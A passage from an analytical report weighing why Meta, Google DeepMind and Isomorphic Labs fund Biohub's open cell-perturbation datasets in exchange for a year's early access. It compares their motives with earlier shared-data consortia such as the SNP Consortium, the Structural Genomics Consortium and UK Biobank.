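A company that pays may also get a say in which experiments Biohub runs. This would add to h, because a free-rider has to accept whatever data appear. It can be worth more than the head start, because a company interested in inflammation gains little from getting data on neurons a year early.

If influence is one reason the funders pay, they should have seats on a committee that chooses the experiments, or contracts that name particular cells. Biohub has not published such terms. The main hints of influence are Jaderberg's phrase "founding member" and 朱's report that AI companies in general are starting to help design experiments as well as use the results. These hints are circumstantial, so the funders' influence can only be inferred.

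Requesting an experiment can reveal a company's research plans. If Isomorphic requested a screen of one rare type of immune cell, a competitor could guess which disease it was working on. *Open data partnerships between firms and universities* (Perkmann and Schildt, 2015) examines how the Structural Genomics Consortium, a charity that publishes protein structures, dealt with this problem for its drug-company sponsors. The paper found that an intermediary can let companies propose research problems while limiting what competitors learn, an arrangement it calls "mediated revealing". Biohub could, for instance, combine the funders' requests into one list without publicly recording who asked for what.

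Perkmann and Schildt also found that the consortium made companies' questions more attractive to academics by letting each side pursue its own goals. A university laboratory might have no interest in a company's drug programme but still want to study the same cells and publish the results. This evidence comes from one case study, which can help explain how such an arrangement works but not how often it succeeds.

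Mediated revealing would do little to hide companies' plans among Biohub's present funders. Two of the three belong to Alphabet, so Meta could easily guess where a request came from if neither it nor Biohub had made it. Guessing would be much harder with ten funders. New members would dilute the head start but hide each company's plans better, which is one reason a drug company might prefer to join a larger group.

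An intermediary also needs the trust of companies that compete with each other. Chan argued on No Priors that Biohub's status as a "neutral nonprofit" draws more people into the work. Google would presumably be less willing to pay Meta for a shared dataset than to pay Biohub. Alphabet's companies evidently found Biohub neutral enough, despite its ties to Meta.

### The skill needed to use the data

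A company might tolerate sharing because it expects to make better use of the data than others can. Economists call the ability to use outside knowledge "absorptive capacity". For cell data, this includes computing power, researchers who can train large models and laboratories that can check the models' predictions.

朱 reports that Jin Xin, deputy head of a Shenzhen research institute belonging to the Chinese genomics group BGI, expects standardised open data to let more institutions take part in AI drug research. Jin thinks competition between companies will shift to how well they combine data production, general-purpose models, experiments and clinical development. If he is right, companies that are strong in all of these lose little by sharing data.

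But skill can't explain why a company pays, because a skilled company would also make good use of data that somebody else had bought. In the rule, skill raises v, but the company gets most of v without paying. Skill helps justify paying only if the company's money creates data that would not otherwise exist, or if working closely with Biohub teaches its staff something they couldn't learn from the published files.

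Large companies may also overestimate their advantage, as the success of the two-person team FlowState in Arc's 2026 contest suggests.

*The Private Impact of Public Data* (Nagaraj, 2022) suggests that outsiders can gain a great deal from public data. It examines how Landsat, NASA's programme for photographing the Earth from space, affected gold exploration. The images show features that suggest gold below, which helps geologists choose where to look before they spend money on drilling. Some regions got usable images later than others, partly because clouds spoiled the pictures. Since clouds have nothing to do with how much gold is in the ground, Nagaraj could compare regions with and without usable images to estimate the effect of the data.

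Significant gold discoveries nearly doubled after Landsat mapped a region, and new entrants' market share rose from about 10% to 25%. Established companies' share fell, but they still made more discoveries than before. If they had made 90 of 100 discoveries before the mapping, they would have made about 150 of 200 after it.

Whether a company should welcome such a result depends on its starting point. Alphabet and Meta are established leaders in AI, and open cell data could help smaller laboratories compete with their biological models. In medicine, though, Isomorphic is the newcomer. Large drug companies have data from decades of private experiments, and public data would narrow that gap. This may help explain why the first commercial funders came from technology rather than the drug industry.

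The gold study is only a partial guide to this deal. NASA paid for Landsat, so the study shows who benefits from public data, not why companies would fund it. A new gold deposit also adds to the known supply, whereas two companies that find the same drug target may compete for the same patients.

### Complements

Two goods are complements if each makes the other more valuable, as printers and ink do. A company that sells one gains when the other gets cheaper. Training data are complements to AI models and computing power, since a laboratory without suitable data has little reason to rent large numbers of chips.

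Some recent evidence suggests that open biological tools and laboratory work are also complements. In 2025 the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, reported that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental protein structures, even though free predictions might have been expected to replace such experiments. However, these scientists may have been more productive to begin with, so the figure could overstate the tool's effect.

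Suppose Biohub's data led laboratories to spend an extra $1 billion a year on computing. If Google supplied a tenth of that computing and kept a quarter of the revenue as profit, it would earn $25 million a year and need four years to recover $100 million. Amazon and Microsoft also rent out computing, so together they could earn far more than Google without giving Biohub anything.

A company that sells complements, meaning products used alongside the data, should want Biohub to publish immediately, because it loses every laboratory that has to wait a year as a customer for that year. The one-year embargo is therefore evidence against selling complements as the companies' main motive. That motive fits Nvidia better, since Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who trains models and does not appear among the commercial funders with early access.

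Zuckerberg was asked on the No Priors podcast whether Biohub's openness had affected his thinking about AI at Meta. He said the two had similar philosophies and that he wanted to put tools in individuals' hands. This supports the idea that he values open data, but he did not say that Meta would profit from it through complements.

### Keeping the data from a rival

A company may also pay to publish data because it fears that a competitor will otherwise own them. Merck did so in the 1990s, when it funded a public collection of gene fragments while other companies were building private ones. The payment can be worthwhile even if the company gains no lead, if it avoids buying a licence from a competitor later.

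Private biological data are becoming more important. In its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), NTI, an American nonprofit that works on security risks, describes proprietary datasets as an emerging way around the shortage of training data. The report cites agreements that let Boltz, a developer of biological AI models, train on Pfizer's private data. OpenFold, a consortium that published all the data behind its protein model, appears to be an exception. NTI warns that if the trend continues, the most advanced capabilities could end up with a few rich companies.

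Meta and Google DeepMind might reasonably prefer a public dataset to one controlled by Illumina or a large drug company. This motive also fits the promise to publish, which a company hoping to own the data would have resisted. But once any group of companies has paid to make cell data public, nobody can monopolise those data, so a company such as OpenAI would be protected from licence fees even if it contributed nothing.

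Isomorphic's participation is harder to explain because the company clearly sees value in keeping some things to itself. NTI notes that Isomorphic credited large gains in its drug-design engine partly to private data and methods. The company may be willing to share general measurements of cells while protecting data closer to its medicines. None of the statements from the October announcement mentions a fear of rivals, so this explanation is an inference.

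### Reputation

Paying for open medical data is good publicity. It can also help a company recruit biologists and gain the goodwill of universities and government agencies whose cooperation it may want later. Free-riders don't get these benefits, so h can include reputation.

Reputation is unlikely to account for most of the money. A company could probably have gotten similar publicity for $10 million, and one that cared mainly about its image would have asked Biohub to drop the embargo, because the embargo invites criticism. Reputation may still have made the decision easier, especially for companies to which $100 million is a small expense.

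Other AI organisations also seem to find such projects attractive. 朱 reports that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to OpenAI, announced more than $125 million in September for public biomedical datasets. Meta and Google may benefit from those datasets, and OpenAI may benefit from Biohub's. If each group expects the others to keep contributing, all of them have less reason to free-ride, because the others might eventually stop paying if one company never does.

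### How the explanations compare

Skill, complements and the fear of a rival's monopoly all make the data more valuable to a company, but a company that doesn't pay gets the same benefits. A company therefore has a reason to pay only if its money creates data that would not otherwise exist or brings something that only funders get.

| Explanation | Effect in the rule | Basis | Fit with the deal |
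|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing the cost | Raises d if nobody else would fill the gap | Isomorphic's and Biohub's own words | Good for new instruments, weaker for ordinary screens |
| Head start | Is h | Biohub's own words | Good, and companies paid Celera for a similar advantage |
| Influence over experiments | Adds to h | Inference from "founding member" | Plausible, but depends on unpublished terms |
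| Skill in using data | Raises v | A BGI scientist's view of the industry | Makes sharing less costly |
| Complements | Raises v | Inference | Weak, because the embargo delays wider use |
| Denying a rival ownership | Raises v | Inference | Fits the promise to publish |
| Reputation | Adds to h | Inference | Probably a minor benefit |

Cost-sharing and the head start are the best-supported explanations, and they work together. In the invented example, the data that a company's own payment creates are worth two-thirds of what it pays, and the head start has to cover the rest. The real proportions could be very different and probably differ between the three companies.

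The next round of funding should help to distinguish between these motives. If drug companies join after Biohub has shortened the year of exclusive access or extended that access to many members, cost-sharing or influence must matter a good deal to them. If they insist on a full year and a small group, they are mainly buying the head start.

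## What each company stands to gain

Isomorphic Labs has the clearest use for the data, because it designs drugs and must choose which proteins to target. Google DeepMind built its best-known scientific models on public data and wants to build a model of the cell. Its commercial gain is less direct, because it lets academics use most of those models for free. Meta's commercial gain is the least clear, because it earns nearly all its revenue from advertising and closed its protein research group in 2023.

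### What Isomorphic's engine predicts

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein and changing what it does. To design one, a chemist needs to know the protein's shape, whether it has a pocket that a molecule could fit into, and how tightly a given molecule would bind. Isomorphic's drug design engine, IsoDDE, is a group of AI models that predict all of these.

Isomorphic Labs (2026) published test results for its IsoDDE engine in February. On the benchmark examples least like its training data, IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how a drug-like molecule sits in a protein. In 334 test cases on antibodies, the large proteins behind many modern medicines, it produced high-quality predictions of how an antibody binds to its target 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3. Its estimates of binding strength were more accurate than those from physics simulations, which take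 far longer and need a laboratory-determined structure to start from.

The company also tested the engine on cereblon, a protein that helps cells dispose of damaged proteins. For 15 years, chemists had known of one main pocket where a drug could attach to it. Another team then found, by experiment, a second pocket that stays closed until a molecule opens it. IsoDDE located both pockets from the protein's sequence alone. Isomorphic already knew where they were, but a chemist could run the same search on a protein nobody has studied.

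All these predictions concern molecules touching one another, not what a cell does after a drug has blocked the protein. Isomorphic said it was showing only part of IsoDDE, so it may have undisclosed models of cells. But its November fundraising release listed expanding "deeper into new biology" among the uses for the new money, which suggests that this work is at an earlier stage.

TYK2, the enzyme in the earlier T-cell example, has three close relatives, JAK1, JAK2 and JAK3. Several drugs that block these relatives carry warnings from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about serious infections, heart problems and cancer. A chemist who wants to treat psoriasis therefore needs a molecule that binds to TYK2 but not to the other three. An engine like IsoDDE can help by predicting how tightly a molecule would bind to each of the four. But it can't, at least on the published evidence,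 predict what blocking TYK2 will do in a T cell, a liver cell or a neuron. A perturbation screen shows those effects approximately.

### How cell data could help Isomorphic

Drugs fail mainly for reasons that better binding predictions don't fix. In a 2022 review, Duxin Sun of the University of Michigan and colleagues attributed 40–50% of failures in clinical trials to drugs that did not work well enough in patients, and about 30% to side effects. Only 10–15% came from poor drug-like properties, such as poor absorption. Some of the drugs that didn't work were weak molecules, which IsoDDE could improve. Many others acted on the intended protein as designed, but it was the wrong protein to target for the disease.

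With a large set of perturbation data, Isomorphic could look for better proteins to target with drugs. It would first compare cells from patients with cells from healthy people and list the genes whose activity differs. It would then search the data for a gene that, when turned down, moves the diseased pattern back towards the healthy one. Next it would check what the same intervention does in heart and liver cells, where a large change would be a warning of possible side effects. If the gene still looked promising, Isomorphic could use IsoDDE to design a molecule that blocks the gene's protein.

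An unusual pattern of gene activity found in the search may be a result of the disease and not its cause, in which case correcting it won't help the patient. So Isomorphic would still need to test each target in its own or a partner's laboratory.

It could also draw on human genetic evidence, much of which is already public. In 2024, Eric Minikel of the Broad Institute and colleagues reported that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetics linked their target to the disease. But this evidence often points to a gene without showing which type of cell matters or whether a drug should raise or lower the gene's activity. Perturbation data could help with both questions, so they should be most useful where genetics has already narrowed the choice of targets.

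Isomorphic's plans make the choice of drug targets more pressing. Demis Hassabis, who runs both Isomorphic and Google DeepMind, said he was building a platform "to do hundreds of drugs a year", according to The Next Web's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn from Sequoia and Greenoaks for AI drug design* (2026). The FDA typically approves about 50 new drugs a year across the whole industry. All the drugs it has ever approved act on roughly 700 human proteins, while humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes. A company that could design hundreds of drugs a year would soon exhaust the familiar targets and need reasons to choose among the proteins encoded by the other 19,000 or so genes. This is an inference from the company's plans, but it is the best commercial argument for Isomorphic to help fund Biohub's data.

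The data would help less in Isomorphic's work for other companies, which often choose the target themselves. On 19 November Isomorphic announced a collaboration with the American drug company Merck on a single cancer target. Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026) describes the target as strategically important to the work and says Merck will supply data for IsoDDE to run on. Cell data can do little to help choose a target the partners have already agreed on, but could still help identify possible side effects.

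Isomorphic's own programmes are in cancer and immunology. Biohub's largest perturbation map so far covers T cells, which matter in both fields. If the company-funded screens extend that map to other immune cells, Isomorphic could use the new data almost immediately.

### What Isomorphic has said about joining

In Biohub's October announcement, Isomorphic's president, Jaderberg, said the company was helping to build "a massive, multimodal data foundation" and hoped to push "the industry closer to the next significant breakthrough". He did not say what Isomorphic itself would gain, and he did not mention targets or side effects.

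Hassabis came closer to describing a commercial use six weeks later, when he announced the new funding and said it would help Isomorphic with "building foundational biology models" and "deepening our systemic disease understanding". Isomorphic Labs also plans a network of partners to study how diseases work. The Virtual Biology Initiative is supposed to supply the kind of data that such models need, though none of this refers to it by name.

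DeepMind published AlphaFold's methods in detail, but Isomorphic has no plans to reveal how IsoDDE works, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. Michael Schaarschmidt, Isomorphic's director of machine learning, said in the article that the company trains on public data, synthetic data and data it tries to license.

Outside scientists disagree about how much the private data matter. Diego del Alamo, a computational biologist at the drug company Takeda, pointed out that Isomorphic had tried hard to get drug companies' private protein structures, so outsiders can't tell how much those structures improved its results. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop the open-source rival Boltz-2, doubts that they were essential, because his team keeps finding improvements using data already available.

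If Corso is right, Isomorphic's advantage comes mostly from its methods, so it loses little by sharing cell measurements with everyone. If private data matter more, Isomorphic could combine the public measurements with data from partners such as Merck, which outsiders can't do. Isomorphic can therefore accept eventual publication in either case.

### Isomorphic's money and its pipeline

MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) puts the total Isomorphic has raised at $7.7 billion across three announced rounds: $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and a separate $5 billion in November 2026. Isomorphic announced both 2026 rounds itself, and AAP's *Isomorphic Labs secures $2.1 Billion funding to scale its AI drug design* carries its release on the first.

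Isomorphic had raised $2.7 billion when it joined the initiative in October. An equal share of the $300 million would have been 3.7% of that amount, and would be 1.3% of what the company has raised to date. Isomorphic has not disclosed its valuation, but The Next Web cites a Bloomberg report that put it at about $50 billion.

Investors have funded Isomorphic Labs, which has not yet tested a drug in people. Hassabis says the company has more than 20 programmes under way, and its partners include Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson. It first hoped to start clinical trials by the end of 2025, then by the end of 2026, according to AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026). In November Hassabis would not give Bloomberg a new date. He said the regulatory submissions were on track and there would be more to announce in 2027, so a first trial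 before then looks unlikely.

Biohub's data will arrive too late to help Isomorphic choose targets for its current drug programmes. The first dataset should be ready around October 2027, and Isomorphic must have picked most of those targets already. The data could still help it decide which existing candidates to take forward. For example, if turning down a gene badly disturbs heart cells, Isomorphic might drop a drug that blocks that gene's protein before spending tens of millions of dollars on a trial.

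Until it has a medicine to sell, Isomorphic earns money from partners. In January 2024, Eli Lilly agreed to pay it $45 million upfront and Novartis $37.5 million, with nearly $3 billion more to come if the projects succeed. AiSeek reports that the Merck deal also includes an upfront payment, milestone payments and a share of sales. Isomorphic could therefore profit from a good target by selling a partner the right to develop the drug, long before patients can buy it.

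A rough calculation shows how little the data need to achieve. Suppose a successful drug is worth $2 billion to Isomorphic on approval, ten years from now, after all the costs of developing it. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that is worth about $770 million today:

$2 billion / 1.1^10 ≈ $771 million

To recover $100 million, the payment must produce an average of 0.13 extra successful drugs. Across 20 future programmes, that means raising each one's chance of success from 10% to about 10.7%. The $2 billion figure is invented, and the improvement must come from paying, not from data Isomorphic could have downloaded later without paying. Even so, a company with many programmes needs only a small improvement in each to recover its payment.

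### What AlphaFold taught Google DeepMind

DeepMind has already benefited from a large public dataset, the Protein Data Bank, which it used to train AlphaFold 2. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. For decades, biologists worked out these shapes one at a time, often by growing crystals of the protein and firing X-rays at them, and deposited the results in the data bank. It opened in 1971 with seven structures and held about 170,000 by the time DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2.

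To predict a protein's shape, AlphaFold 2 first searches public databases for related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close in the folded protein. The network uses these clues to predict a position for every atom. During training, DeepMind repeatedly compared the predicted positions with the measured structure and adjusted the network to reduce the error. It then had the network predict structures for about 350,000 more proteins, kept the confident predictions and trained on those as well.

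DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 in a few weeks on 128 of Google's specialised AI processors, a modest amount of computing even then. The data cost far more to produce. The managers of the Protein Data Bank have estimated that determining each structure again would cost about $100,000 on average, or $17 billion for 170,000 of them. That is more than 50 times what Meta, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic are now contributing. Governments and charities had funded most of that work, and DeepMind almost none of it. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind later shared half of the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry for predicting protein structures.

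DeepMind could use the Protein Data Bank free of charge for AlphaFold only because scientists had spent fifty years filling it. Cell biologists have no comparable archive, so DeepMind cannot rely on others having already paid for the data. Hassabis has often said that AI suits problems with a huge number of possible answers, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator. Predicting how cells respond meets the first condition, but there is too little data, and nobody can simulate a human cell accurately. By paying now, DeepMind may get to work on the problem years earlier than if it waited for public data to grow without its funding.

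Open data also helped DeepMind's rivals. A team led by David Baker at the University of Washington published a similar protein model, RoseTTAFold, the same week in 2021 that DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's methods. DeepMind and Isomorphic announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, and about six months later researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, an open model of similar accuracy. If DeepMind's lead in cell models were also about six months, a year's head start on the data could extend it to eighteen months. That would be a good reason to want early access, but DeepMind has also built a reputation by letting others use its results. Isomorphic Labs reports that more than 3 million researchers have used the free database of AlphaFold predictions.

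Cell responses are harder to predict than protein shapes. Most proteins settle into one main shape, so there is usually a clear right answer for a given sequence, but a cell's response varies with the circumstances. AlphaFold could also learn from hundreds of millions of protein sequences that had survived natural selection, whereas scientists have to run experiments to produce each cell response. Protein modellers have had a respected blind contest since 1994, while cell modellers still disagree about how to score their predictions. DeepMind has good reason to think that shared data can make a scientific problem solvable, but AlphaFold gives it little idea of how much data cells will need.

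### DeepMind's models of genomes and cells

Since AlphaFold, DeepMind has moved from proteins to DNA. AlphaGenome, which it announced in June 2025, takes up to a million letters of DNA as input and predicts, among other things, how active nearby genes will be in different tissues. To estimate a mutation's effect, a researcher runs the model on the sequence with and without the mutation and compares the predictions. DeepMind trained AlphaGenome on public measurements from large research consortia, so it again benefited from data that others had paid for.

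AlphaGenome can predict that a mutation makes TYK2 less active, but not how that reduction affects the rest of the cell. Perturbation data record those effects. A developer who combined a model like AlphaGenome with one trained on perturbation data could start from a patient's DNA and predict which cells will behave differently and how. Biohub has built its own models for parts of this work, including VariantFormer, a free model released in November 2025 that predicts gene activity from a person's genetic variants.

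Google has also trained language models to analyse cells. In October 2025 it released C2S-Scale, built with Yale University on Gemma, its family of open language models. The developers represent each cell as a "sentence" that lists its genes from most to least active. They used the model to search more than 4,000 drugs for one that would make tumour cells more visible to the immune system only when a little interferon was already present, and identified silmitasertib, an experimental cancer drug. In laboratory cells, combining the drug with a low dose of interferon increased the display of the relevant immune markers by about half.

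CellGemma followed in December 2026 with much broader tests, and its weakest results were for genes in unfamiliar cells. New perturbation data from many cell types would address that weakness. DeepMind can therefore use the data with a model it already has, while it isn't clear that Meta can do the same.

Hassabis was interested in cells long before these models existed. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he called a virtual cell a long-held dream and suggested starting with yeast, a single-celled organism that biologists know well. He imagined building up to a virtual cell in stages. AlphaFold 2 predicts single proteins, and AlphaFold 3 predicts how pairs of molecules fit together. Later models would cover chains of interactions and eventually the whole cell.

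That plan starts from molecules, whereas CellGemma learns from gene counts and doesn't need data on which proteins touch each other. Biohub's programme could serve both approaches, with screens for CellGemma and images of proteins inside frozen cells for a model built up from molecules. DeepMind has reason to want both kinds of measurement, while Isomorphic would probably prefer the screens.

### How DeepMind and Isomorphic divide the work

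DeepMind builds general scientific models and usually publishes its methods, though it often restricts commercial use of its models. Isomorphic designs drugs and keeps its drug design engine, IsoDDE, private. The two companies developed AlphaFold 3 together, but Isomorphic presented IsoDDE as its own work and thanked DeepMind for "productive discussions and collaboration". Hassabis heads both companies, so he can decide what each focuses on.

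If the companies divide the work on cells the same way, DeepMind would train a general model of how cells respond, and Isomorphic would use it to choose and check drug targets. That would explain why both joined, but not why both are paying. They may both be paying partly because Isomorphic has outside shareholders. If DeepMind alone had paid, it might have had to charge Isomorphic for the data or explain to Alphabet's shareholders why it was giving the data to a company that Alphabet no longer wholly owns. Separate payments may also give each company its own say over the experiments. This is conjecture, since neither company has published its terms.

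DeepMind's and Isomorphic's interests could diverge once they have a good model. DeepMind gains reputation by releasing it, but Isomorphic's competitors could then use it too. A licence that allows only academic use, like AlphaFold 3's, would protect Isomorphic while letting DeepMind publish.

Google could earn money from a cell model by charging drug companies to use it through its cloud business, or by making Gemini more useful to scientists. But Alphabet may gain more from a rise in Isomorphic's value than from any fees for using a model. Alphabet joined the November round, but the size of its stake isn't public. If it owned half of Isomorphic and the company were worth $50 billion, a 1% rise in Isomorphic's value would add $250 million to Alphabet's holding. That is more than the $200 million that DeepMind and Isomorphic would pay together if the three funders split the cost equally.

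### Meta's protein models and the team that left

Meta once had one of the world's leading groups in this field. From 2019 its researchers, led by Alex Rives, applied the methods behind language models to proteins. They hid some of the amino acids in millions of protein sequences and trained models to predict them from the rest. The models learned which changes evolution tolerates, and the researchers found that they had also learned a good deal about protein shapes. They called the models ESM, for evolutionary scale modelling.

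In 2022 the group used ESM-2 to build ESMFold, which predicts a protein's shape from a single sequence. ESMFold was less accurate on average than AlphaFold 2 but much faster, up to 60 times for short proteins, because AlphaFold 2 usually has to search for related proteins first. Using about 2,000 AI chips, Meta ran ESMFold for two weeks and predicted more than 600 million structures, mostly of proteins from microbes that scientists had never grown in a laboratory. Meta published the results as a free atlas.

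Meta closed the group in 2023 while cutting costs and concentrating on AI products. The *Financial Times* reported the closure that August and said the team had about a dozen scientists. Rives and several colleagues founded EvolutionaryScale to continue the work and raised $142 million from investors including Amazon and Nvidia. In 2024 they used their ESM3 model to design a working fluorescent protein that shared only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one.

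The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative bought EvolutionaryScale in November 2025 for an undisclosed price, and its 50 employees joined Biohub, Axios reported. In May 2026 Biohub released a new protein language model, a structure predictor and an atlas of 6.8 billion proteins. Axios reported that the atlas has 1.1 billion predicted structures, nearly twice as many as Meta published in 2022, but cautioned that the work was still some steps away from a drug that passes clinical trials.

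Research that began at Meta has continued at a start-up and then at a charity founded by Meta's chief executive. Three years before the deal, Meta had a successful biology group and decided it wasn't worth keeping, which makes its payment hard to explain commercially. Either the company has changed its mind about the business, or it has other reasons to pay.

Meta still does some scientific research. In May 2025, it released Open Molecules 2025 with Berkeley Lab and other partners. This public dataset contains more than 100 million quantum-mechanical calculations on molecules, which took about six billion hours of processor time. Battery designers and chemists can train models on it. Meta also studies how to decode language from brain activity. Neither project is research on cells, but Open Molecules shows that Meta will spend heavily on scientific data and give it away without an obvious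 product in mind.

### What Meta could get from the deal

Zuckerberg's public explanations mostly concern Biohub. When he and Chan reorganised their philanthropy in 2025, he told Biohub that "accelerating science is the most positive impact we think we can make". That explains why he gives his own money, but not what Meta's other shareholders get for theirs. The Reuters article on the October deal, carried by KSL, quotes Chan and Rives, both of Biohub, and nobody speaking for Meta. Meta's commercial reasons therefore have to be inferred from what it could do with the data.

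Meta could use Biohub's data to make its general AI models better at biology. Its rivals are moving into the field. OpenAI announced models for biological research in April 2026, and Anthropic has opened a laboratory for physical experiments. CellGemma shows that a team can adapt a language model to predict how cells respond, so Meta might not need to rebuild a large biology group first. But most of Meta's users want help with writing, shopping or finding a video, and data on T-cell responses won't make its WhatsApp assistant noticeably better at those tasks or sell more advertising. Meta would need customers among scientists and drug companies, a market in which it has little presence.

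The payment could also be a cheap way for Meta to prepare in case models of cells become a large business around 2030. Meta would already know the data, the standards and the people involved. A 2% chance of a $5 billion gain would justify paying $100 million. But Meta could get most of this benefit for free by waiting for publication and hiring biologists if the field grew.

Recruitment is a smaller benefit, but it would come sooner. Some of the best AI researchers want to work on science, and Meta lost a group of them in 2023. Paying for Biohub's data might help Meta recruit others, although a researcher who wants to study cells could go directly to Biohub or DeepMind, where the work is happening.

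Zuckerberg's personal commitment to Biohub probably helps explain Meta's payment. He controls Meta, wants the project to succeed and needed outside funders to show that others would support it. Meta's name and money may have made it easier to bring in Alphabet. This is also conjecture, but it explains the payment more easily than any of the commercial explanations and doesn't require Meta to have a product in mind. The commercial explanations will be much more plausible if Meta starts hiring biologists or releases its own model of the cell during the exclusive year.

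### How soon the data could become revenue

If the first dataset arrives around October 2027, each of the three companies could train a model on it within months and have something to use or sell in 2028. After that, they could benefit in different ways. The dates below are rough estimates and assume the data prove useful.

| Company | Likeliest route to revenue | Earliest plausible date | Main obstacle |
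|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google charges laboratories and drug companies to use a cell model | 2028 | Free models from Biohub and universities |
| Isomorphic Labs | A partner pays for a drug candidate aimed at a target found in the data | 2029 or 2030 | The target must hold up in the laboratory |
| Isomorphic Labs | Sales of an approved medicine | 2038 or later | About nine in ten candidates fail in trials |
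| Meta | None established | Unclear | No drug business and few scientific customers |

Google could start earning soonest, but probably not much. Biohub intends to train its own models on the same data and has made its earlier ones free, so Google could charge a good price only for a clearly better model. It might have one during the year of exclusive access, but once the data are public, any lead will depend on its methods and computing power.

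Isomorphic would wait longer for a larger reward. After October 2027, it would usually have to pick a target, confirm it in the laboratory and design a molecule that works in animals before a partner agreed to a deal. Drug companies commonly take four or five years to do this, and Isomorphic hopes to be much faster. A partner might also pay earlier, for a target and a plausible design. Two upfront payments the size of those from Lilly and Novartis would cover most of a $100 million contribution. An approved drug could repay it many times over, but at the industry's usual pace, no drug for a target chosen in 2028 would reach patients before 2038. Isomorphic still has more to gain from early access than Google or Meta does, because a drug patent lasts longer than a lead in software.

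### The payments beside the companies' budgets

The cost is small for Alphabet and Meta. In 2025, Alphabet spent about $91 billion on data centres, servers and other capital projects, and Meta spent about $72 billion. The table assumes an equal split of the $300 million because the actual split isn't public.

| Company | Point of comparison | Size | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's capital spending in 2025 | $91 billion | 0.11%, or about 10 hours of spending |
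| Meta | Its capital spending in 2025 | $72 billion | 0.14%, or about 12 hours of spending |
| Isomorphic Labs | All the money it had raised by October 2026 | $2.7 billion | 3.7% |
| Isomorphic Labs | All the money it had raised by December 2026 | $7.7 billion | 1.3% |

If the companies pay over five years, each would spend $20 million a year, and the shares in the table for Alphabet and Meta would fall to a fifth. In 2020 Olivier Wouters of the London School of Economics and colleagues estimated the average cost of bringing a new drug to market, including failures, at $1.3 billion. The whole $300 million is less than a quarter of that.

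Sums this small are weak evidence of what Alphabet and Meta expect to gain. When a company spends $100 million in half a day, its leaders can approve that much without a detailed business case, because the project interests them, because it might be useful one day or because a rival has joined. Isomorphic had less to spend and, when it signed, no drug in trials. If it paid anything close to a third of the total, its decision is the best evidence that any of the funders expects to make money from the data.

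## Other ways companies have paid for biological data

UK Biobank, a British charity that follows the health of half a million volunteers, gave funders a head start on data before Biohub did. In three large projects since 2017, companies have paid to analyse the volunteers' blood and DNA in exchange for early access to the results. Isomorphic Labs is helping to fund the latest project. Other companies have paid for data that everyone received at once, and some are building private collections of cell data.

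### Data that everyone received at once

In 1999, drug companies and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, formed the SNP Consortium to map places where people's DNA commonly differs by a single letter. Each such place is called a single nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP. If one version of a SNP is more common in people with diabetes than in people without it, a gene nearby may affect the disease, so the map would help researchers find drug targets.

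*The commercial roots of the genomic commons* (Sturdy, 2025) argues that the companies acted mainly to protect themselves. In July 1997 Abbott Laboratories had announced that it would invest up to $45 million in Genset, a Paris biotechnology company, to build two private SNP databases and patent the valuable entries. Drug companies would then have had to negotiate licences to use them. They already knew that private data could be expensive. SmithKline Beecham paid $125 million in 1993 for exclusive access to one company's collection of gene fragments, whereas Merck started its public collection the next year with $10 million.

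Thirteen companies eventually joined the SNP Consortium, including IBM and Motorola. They paid about $3 million each, and the Wellcome Trust added $14 million. Members saw the data no earlier than anyone else. The consortium filed patent applications only to record the dates of its discoveries, so that nobody could patent them later, and then let the applications lapse.

It aimed to find 300,000 SNPs in two years. By the end of 2001 it had published 1.4 million, and the total later reached 1.8 million, according to *Openness as infrastructure*, a paper on open science. Sturdy reports that by 2005 even the most confident commercial rivals had conceded they might as well give their own SNPs away.

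Companies will therefore pay for shared data without getting any privileges in return, at least when the amount is small and a rival threatens to own the alternative. Biohub's funders are paying far more, and none has publicly cited a threat like Genset's.

The Structural Genomics Consortium, a charity that publishes protein structures, has also given its members no head start since it began in 2003. Members instead influence its work by nominating proteins in confidence. *Open Access Target Validation Is a More Efficient Way*, a paper that argues for this model, says the consortium takes out no patents and puts all its results in the public domain. A member can still patent a drug it designs using a published structure.

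By 2013 the consortium had produced 1,195 protein structures and 98 antibodies, and nine large drug companies were taking part, according to *Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships*. The consortium contributed 20.5% of the novel structures that the Protein Data Bank released in 2008, according to *SGC* (Lee, Atienza-Herrero and colleagues, 2009). DeepMind later trained AlphaFold 2 on the Protein Data Bank's structures, so it benefited from work that drug companies had helped to pay for.

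The consortium also makes chemical probes, molecules that block one protein so that scientists can see what it does. In 2010 its scientists and a team at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston published a probe called JQ1, which blocks proteins that help switch genes on. They sent samples to laboratories that asked for them. Several drug companies later tested similar molecules in cancer patients.

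### UK Biobank's exomes

UK Biobank recruited its volunteers between 2006 and 2010. It stores their samples and links the measurements to their medical records. Its data are less open than Biohub's are meant to be, because researchers must apply, pay a fee and work on a restricted online platform. Both companies and universities can apply.

The first project with a head start covered the volunteers' exomes, the 1–2% of the genome that carries the instructions for proteins. In March 2017 Regeneron, an American drug company with a large sequencing laboratory, and Britain's GSK agreed to pay for sequencing the first 50,000. The plan then was to finish all 500,000 by 2022.

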